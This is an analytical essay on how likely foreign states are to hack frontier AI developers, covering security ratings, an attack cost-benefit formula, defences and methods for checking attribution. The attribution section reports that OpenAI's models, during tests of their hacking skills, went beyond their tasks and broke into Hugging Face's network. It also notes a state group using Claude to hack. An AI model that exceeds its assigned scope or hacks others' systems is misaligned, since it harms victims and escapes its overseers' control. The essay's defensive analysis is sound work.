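In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below RAND's security level 3, which should stop criminal groups but not a well-resourced state operation. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the law should require the companies to do much more. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

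The ratings would be weak evidence on their own, since they rest largely on unnamed sources. But according to Gupta, Anthropic had already conceded their main point in its August 2026 risk report, acknowledging that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Anthropic also claimed that no leading developer had reached the required level. That claim deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems and the claim makes it look better.

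The August report also described an actual lapse in which contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access lasted several weeks and for about two of them included Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

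There is no sign that a state was involved, but a state could use the same kind of route. An intelligence agency that recruited such a contractor could query a restricted model without stealing it, and perhaps without much technical skill. Anthropic needed an outside tip, which suggests it might have taken longer to notice by itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a commentary on the report, points out another gap: offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

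The report also revealed an internal model that a foreign service might want. Anthropic never intended to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Rivals can't distil an unreleased model, so theft may be the only way to obtain it. The report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but that estimate covers how its models behave, not how well the company protects them from theft.

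Weak protection gives hackers an opportunity to steal models, but the Israeli news site ynet notes that the newspaper's account contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

A level 3 rating also does little to help rank the states that might attack an American developer. China, Russia and Israel can all mount operations that level 3 isn't designed to stop, so differences in motive matter more. Iran may be less able to steal a well-guarded model, but it has repeatedly disrupted large companies, and RAND's scale doesn't cover disruption. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no comparable public rating, so the United States' opportunity to attack them is harder to judge.

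### When an attack would be worthwhile

The five questions about each state can be put into one inequality. An attack is worthwhile if:

**p × G > C + q × (R + A)**

- p is the chance that the operation succeeds.
- G is what success would add to the best substitute.
- C is the cost of the operation.
- q is the chance that the victim's government blames the state.
- R is the harm from the response.
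- A is the value of the access the state would lose.

The points below are illustrative, not estimates. They are useful for finding out which assumptions change the answer.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals an American model | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 3 + 0.5 × (20 + 5) = 15.5 | Yes |
| The same, with blame more likely | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 3 + 0.7 × (20 + 5) = 20.5 | No |
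| Iran disrupts an American developer in peacetime | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 2 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 | No |
| Iran does the same in wartime | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 | Yes |
| Israel steals from an American developer | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 3 + 0.3 × 90 = 30 | No |

In the Iranian and Israeli cases, the single figure multiplied by q is R and A together.

China's decision is close. The theft stops being worthwhile if either the chance of blame rises from 50% to 60% or the chance of success falls from 30% to 25%. Better security by the developer or better attribution by a government could therefore change the decision without being perfect.

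The size of China's gain is just as important and much harder to measure. If American models lead by seven months and a stolen one takes a month to install, China gains six months, so the 60 points in the example amount to 10 for each month gained. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A six-month lead would make the expected gain 0.3 × 50 = 15, just below the cost of 15.5. A nine-month lead would make it 0.3 × 80 = 24. People who agree about everything except the lead could therefore disagree about whether the theft makes sense for China. The former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos told Axios that China might have private models that are "really, really good". If it does, it has less to gain than it would appear from its public models.

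The war changes the answer for Iran mainly by reducing the further punishment Iran has to fear. Doubling the gain from 6 points to 12 would still leave it far below the 34 points of loss, while changing only the response would make gain and loss equal at 6.

But Iran's war in late 2026 is not all-out, and the United States could still do much more damage. The wartime attack is worthwhile only if R and A total less than 12.5 points. If they total 15, the downside would be 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14 points, and Iran would do better to wait.

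Secrecy hardly affects the result for Israel. Subtracting 3 points for the operation from the 4 points of gain leaves only 1, so even a 2% chance of blame would make the theft a bad choice. Information about American officials' plans could be worth much more to Israel than a model, but it would have to be worth more than 75 points to justify stealing it if the other figures stayed the same.

The same approach shows why the United States and Russia have little reason to steal model weights. If a Chinese model were worth 5 points to the United States and the chance of success were 50%, the expected gain would be 2.5, less than the operating cost of 3. Stolen weights might put Russia three months ahead of where a free Chinese model would, but Russia would have chips for only a tenth of the use it wanted, so the lead would be worth about 3 points. With a 30% chance of success, the expected gain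 is 0.9. These results don't apply to spying on unreleased research or customers, which requires few chips and may be worth far more.

### What the inequality leaves out

The formula treats discovery and blame as the same event. A company that finds an intruder will shut it out whether or not anyone can identify the state behind it, so the risk of losing access depends on the chance of discovery. This hardly matters when A is 5 points, but it matters a great deal for sabotage, where a state may be risking years of access to a rival's research.

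A state can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). But the state pays for each attempt, and a failed one may lead the developer to improve its defences.

Even when the assessment favours an attack, the state may not carry one out, because its best hackers have other work. China, for example, might gain more from breaking into a defence ministry. An AI developer has to be a better target than the alternatives, especially for the few operations that receive a state's greatest effort.

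The formula also omits the danger of doing nothing, which is central to the case for preventive sabotage. A government that expected a rival's model to threaten its survival would count avoiding that threat as part of G, which could then become very large. An analyst can't use the inequality to test whether that fear is reasonable, and one who assumes the fear is unlimited can justify almost any forecast of attack.

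### Comparing the five states

The table uses ICD 203's terms to rate how likely the state's own services are to attempt such an operation, successfully or not, against at least one frontier AI developer in the named country within the next year. The ratings assume peacetime unless the table gives another condition. They are judgements based on public evidence, not calculated frequencies.

| State and target | Espionage | Pre-positioning | Disruption | Sabotage of a model |
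|---|---|---|---|---|
| China against an American developer | Very likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely; roughly even chance in a war over Taiwan | Very unlikely |
| United States against a Chinese developer | Very likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely; roughly even chance in a war over Taiwan | Very unlikely |
| Russia against an American or European developer | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely; roughly even chance if Ukraine's forces depend on the company | Almost no chance |
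| Iran against an American developer | Roughly even chance | Unlikely | Unlikely; roughly even chance while the present war lasts | Almost no chance |
| Israel against an American developer | Unlikely | Almost no chance | Almost no chance | Almost no chance |

The five states have different aims for espionage. Only China has a strong reason to steal a frontier model's weights, and there is a roughly even chance that it will try within the year. The United States would mostly want to know what Chinese developers have achieved. Russia, Iran and Israel have more reason to target a developer's customers than to steal weights, which would be a poor use of their hackers' time.

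China and the United States get the same ratings because the evidence is similar in kind. Each has strong reasons to find out what the other's AI developers are doing, and each has a record of breaking into the other's technology companies. There is no public case of either government breaking into the other country's AI developers to steal research.

Confidence in these espionage judgements is moderate, since they rest on motive and on operations against similar companies. Confidence in the pre-positioning column is low because the public evidence concerns power, water and communications networks, and outsiders would not see a successful operation.

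The table's last column could change fastest. If Chinese or American leaders became convinced that the other side was about to automate its AI research, sabotage would become more likely within months, even if hackers' skills hadn't improved. Israel's row would also be different if the target were Iranian, since hackers with suspected links to Israel have repeatedly disrupted Iranian companies.

### Whom to defend against, and what it costs

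An American developer should protect its weights and research with China in mind, protect customers' data with Russia in mind, and prepare for outages with Iran in mind. It doesn't need a separate plan for Israel, because measures that stop Chinese theft also stop Israeli theft. It should prepare for outages separately from theft, because an attacker can take a service offline without accessing the weights.

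For theft, level 4 is the natural minimum, because RAND designed it with leading state-sponsored groups in mind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a similar minimum for models that companies use only internally. It notes that OpenAI already accepts in its safety framework that such models may need more protection than released ones. The months-gained calculation supports this, since an unreleased model gives a thief the longest lead.

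Stronger protection for the weights may also lead attackers to change their plans, which NIST calls threat shifting. A Chinese agency that gave up on the weights might recruit a researcher instead and still obtain the training techniques.

Rosen says that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. All of this slows research. ynet reports that, to improve security, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of staff to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. Six weeks is roughly a third of the four-month lead that the best closed models have over free ones, or a fifth of a seven-month American lead over China.

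Whether a 1.4-month delay to improve security is worthwhile depends on how much theft it prevents. Suppose a rival that stole a model three months before its release would gain six months. If a month of delay for the developer is as bad as a month of gain for the rival, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that theft by at least 1.4 ÷ 6, or about 23 percentage points. If the same improvements protect three models, a reduction of about 8 points for each is enough. The developer could also shorten the delay by applying the strictest rules only to its most capable unreleased models.

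The developer may still decide against these precautions, because it bears the whole delay while its country shares the harm from a theft. A competitor that skipped them could also overtake it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared ways of dealing with this problem. It concluded that government-enforced standards would give the best protection against foreign states but would also burden the industry most. Voluntary cooperation would avoid that burden but leave security uneven.

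A rule that applied to every high-risk American developer would stop them from gaining on each other by neglecting security. But it wouldn't slow Chinese developers, so the United States would still lose some of its lead. Government help could reduce that loss. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments, which might reveal which of their projects a foreign service is targeting. They could then accept delays on only those projects.

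## Checking the assessment for errors

The ratings for the five states depend on how an analyst has read the evidence, and a few kinds of misreading are especially common.

### Seeing a state where there was none

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and they had gone beyond their assigned tasks.

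During those five days, an analyst could have built a plausible case against a foreign state, because the target was valuable and the intruder was skilled. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI's announcement, warned that state hackers and criminals were developing their own AI tools. But it didn't blame either group for the intrusion, and Hugging Face also left open who was responsible.

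The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum is harder to judge. The intruder stole employees' discussions but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that executives didn't tell federal law enforcement because they thought a private individual was responsible, but that some employees feared China could steal the company's technology in the same way.

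The FBI never had a chance to check the executives' belief at the time, so it isn't proof. An analyst should list the culprit as unconfirmed but probably not a state.

In both cases, the argument that a state was responsible would rest on who might have wanted the information. An analyst who has identified only a possible motive still needs evidence that the suspect did it.

### Treating a company as its government

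In April 2026 the White House published a memorandum blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China" for distilling American models. But the headline of TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation* said the White House had accused China. A reader who saw only the headline would think the US government had accused the Chinese state of running the distillation campaigns.

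The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes the same leap, though more carefully. It calls the release of open-weight models "a deliberate PRC strategy", backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on China. State support is relevant evidence, but a company that trails its American competitors also has a commercial reason to give models away, which is to win users.

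A good check is to swap the countries. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Few people would call that an operation by the US government. Similarly, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, but this doesn't show that officials decide which models Meta publishes.

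The countries do differ, since Chinese law gives the government more power over companies. An analyst who thinks this matters in a particular case should look for an order, a payment or a meeting that connects officials to what the company did.

### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival sees the world as one's own analysts do. For example, India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence, even though the party that had just taken office had campaigned on making India a nuclear power. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the inquiry, said that American officials had expected the new government to behave as they would have.

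An American analyst who expects superintelligence within a few years could make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing expects it too. The House Homeland Security Committee's account suggests that China mainly wants foreign companies to depend on its models. If so, a cheap model that thousands of them use could be worth more to Beijing than a slightly better stolen one.

But the committee's account may be based partly on American experience. It compares the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. That history shows how Americans came to depend on Chinese technology, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese officials now want from AI.

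Mirror-imaging is likely when an assessment explains a rival's aims without citing the rival's plans, budgets or decisions. Public documents can mislead, but an analyst who cites them at least has to explain why the rival's real aims would differ from its stated ones.

### What silence about stolen weights shows

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier developer's model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by anyone as of December 2025. A year later, the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security didn't describe one either. In February 2026, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats (skilled, often state-backed groups), according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*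 (2026).

In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online a few days after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The public learned of the leak because the files were available to download, but a spy agency would keep its copy secret.

States may have held back, tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing, and all three would leave the same public record. A victim may also know about a theft and say nothing. The public learned of the OpenAI forum breach more than a year after it happened, and only because the *New York Times* reported it.

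A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against a theft if a theft would be likely to come out. An analyst who starts with a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights should therefore lower that estimate more if such a theft would probably have become public.

**Chance of theft, given silence = (0.3 × chance a theft stays secret) ÷ (0.3 × chance a theft stays secret + 0.7)**

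If 80% of such thefts would stay secret, the estimate falls only from 30% to 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26%. If only 20% would, it falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%. These figures are illustrative, but the first case is probably closer to the truth, since a thief can copy weights without disturbing the original.

### Sources with something to gain

Much of the evidence about attacks on AI companies comes from organisations with a stake in the conclusions. Just Security notes that three American developers made the distillation charges of February 2026. These developers compete with the Chinese companies they accused. Security vendors sell protection against the threats they describe. One of them, CrowdStrike, attributed most state intrusions into technology companies to China-linked groups. Chinese state media blamed the United States for the attacks on DeepSeek, while a Chinese security company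 found more varied origins.

A source's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. It helps to ask whether the source would have said the same thing if the opposite were true. OpenAI had good reason to hope that someone else had broken into Hugging Face, so its admission of responsibility is strong evidence. Anthropic would also have been unlikely to admit gaps in its security if there were none.

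Analysts can also count one source several times. Dozens of outlets covered the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, but the ratings came from two unnamed people. The claim also became stronger as it spread. Daily Sabah gave the companies' rating as "at or just below" level 3, while the summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both below level 3. When an assessment cites "multiple reports" for a claim, the analyst should trace each report to the person who first made the claim.

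### False flags

In a false-flag operation, the attacker plants evidence that points to someone else. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, taking down the official website and the stadium's Wi-Fi. Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and some researchers saw links to Chinese groups.

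Researchers at Kaspersky then found that someone had forged part of the malware to match a known North Korean program. In October 2020 the United States charged officers of Russia's GRU with the attack. Russia had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping and let its athletes compete only under a neutral name. North Korea would have been an odd culprit, since it had sent athletes and a senior delegation to the same ceremony.

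Attackers can easily copy code, working hours and fragments of language, so an analyst should be suspicious when these are the only clues and all point to the same convenient culprit. A source inside the attacking service, or a mistake that exposes an operator's real identity, is much harder to fake. But most attackers don't go to the trouble of planting false clues, and an analyst who dismisses every clue as a possible plant can never blame anyone.

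### Comparing explanations in a table

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for their favourite explanation. The analyst lists the possible explanations and scores how well each piece of evidence fits each one, from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative scores and ranks the explanation with the least evidence against it first.

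The table applies this to an invented intrusion at an AI company.

| Explanation | Copied research notes, ignored payment data | Code resembles a Chinese group's | No ransom demand or sale in six weeks | Thousands of actions in a weekend, little attempt to hide | Minus scores only | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage | +2 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Criminals | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −4 | −4 |
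| Curious individual | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Another company's stray AI agent | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +3 |

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) favours the AI agent hypothesis because nothing in the table counts against it. An analyst who looked only for supporting evidence would instead choose state espionage, which has four points in its favour to the AI agent's three.

The result depends heavily on one cell, the −2 that espionage gets for the burst of activity because spies normally try to hide. But the state-linked group GTG-1002 let Claude do most of its hacking, so a state operation might also produce such a burst. If the analyst changes the −2 to −1, espionage and the stray agent tie at +3 when all scores are added, and the agent leads by only one point under ACH.

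The table also leaves out how common each cause is. If state spies caused ten times as many such intrusions as stray agents did, a stray agent would be the more likely explanation only if it fit the evidence more than ten times as well.

### Whether the method works

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. All 50 judged which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Half of them, chosen at random, had learned ACH and used it for the task. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare the analysts' answers with them.

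The analysts who used ACH gave probabilities that were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for those who didn't use it and 33 for random guesses. The difference between the two groups of analysts could be due to chance, but there was no sign that ACH helped. Those who used it were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but their probabilities were no more accurate.

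Mandel and colleagues think the rule about minus scores is part of the problem. Under that rule, an explanation with four pieces of strong support and one strong objection loses to one with almost no support and a single mild objection. Falsification works for universal claims, since one black swan disproves "all swans are white", but a single piece of contrary evidence seldom disproves a claim about who carried out a particular attack.

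Simple arithmetic helped far more. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to well over 100%, and correcting this reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%. Small groups gave most of the benefit of averaging, so a company could get much of it by averaging the answers of three people who work separately.

For example, an analyst might assign probabilities of 60%, 10%, 20% and 50% to the four explanations for the invented intrusion. These add up to 140%. Subtracting ten points from each gives 50%, 0%, 10% and 40%. The zero comes only from the arithmetic, so the analyst should still ask whether criminals could have carried out the intrusion.

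The layout of the table may matter too. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff the same evidence in different formats. The answer that suggested they had counted only supporting evidence was chosen by 62% of those who saw the explanations in columns, as in Heuer's layout, and 39% of those who saw them in rows, as in the table above.

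Confirmation bias may also be less common among professionals than Heuer feared. In a second study by Dhami and colleagues, only 19% of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets relied solely on supporting evidence, while 66% weighed both sides. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman et al., 2021) found no confirmation bias among law students, whether or not they had learned ACH. Many of those who had learned it didn't apply it properly.

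In all of these experiments except the one with law students, participants received the full evidence, and in the British test they were told to assume it was true. Someone investigating a real intrusion has to find the evidence and decide whether an attacker planted it. ACH might help more in a real investigation by reminding people to consider explanations such as a stray AI agent, but these experiments didn't test that.

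### Indicators agreed in advance

An analyst can also write down beforehand which events would change the assessment. This makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence or to treat every new incident as confirmation.

A useful indicator is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. A rise in Chinese intrusions into technology companies would be a poor indicator of planned sabotage, because it fits ordinary spying just as well. Finding Chinese state hackers in the systems that control a developer's training runs, with no sign that they had copied anything, would be a better indicator. A decision by Beijing to make Chinese companies stop relying on American models by a fixed date would be better too, though it could also be a precaution against sanctions.

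The list of indicators should include events that would lower the estimate. If outside investigators thoroughly searched a developer's training systems and found no implants, the analyst should consider pre-positioning less likely at that developer. Each indicator needs a deadline and someone responsible for checking it.

The method is sensible, but ACH was also recommended because it seemed sensible. Mandel and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies adopted most of their structured techniques for the same reason and did little to test whether they worked.

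### Forecasts that can be scored

The surest way to test analysts' judgements is to compare their forecasts with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two analysts forecast whether a developer or its government will confirm by the end of 2027 that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. One puts the probability at 5% and the other at 30%. If there is no confirmation, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0025 and 0.09. If there is, they are about 0.90 and 0.49, so the first analyst does much worse for having been too sure. A single result could be luck, but dozens of forecasts would show who was better.

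Research on real forecasts is more encouraging than research on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared more than 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened and found that they were generally good but too cautious. Moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent removed much of the error. In forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011, volunteers became more accurate after brief training in probability and when they worked in teams.

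Those results came mostly from political and military questions whose outcomes anyone could check. Attacks on AI companies are often secret, so people outside government may be unable to score a forecast that China is "very likely" to attempt espionage, even if it is right. The question about stolen weights has the same weakness, because it depends on public confirmation and a theft could remain secret for years.

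An AI developer can partly solve this by forecasting outcomes it will see itself, such as how many employees will report suspicious approaches next quarter or whether outside security testers will reach the model weights.
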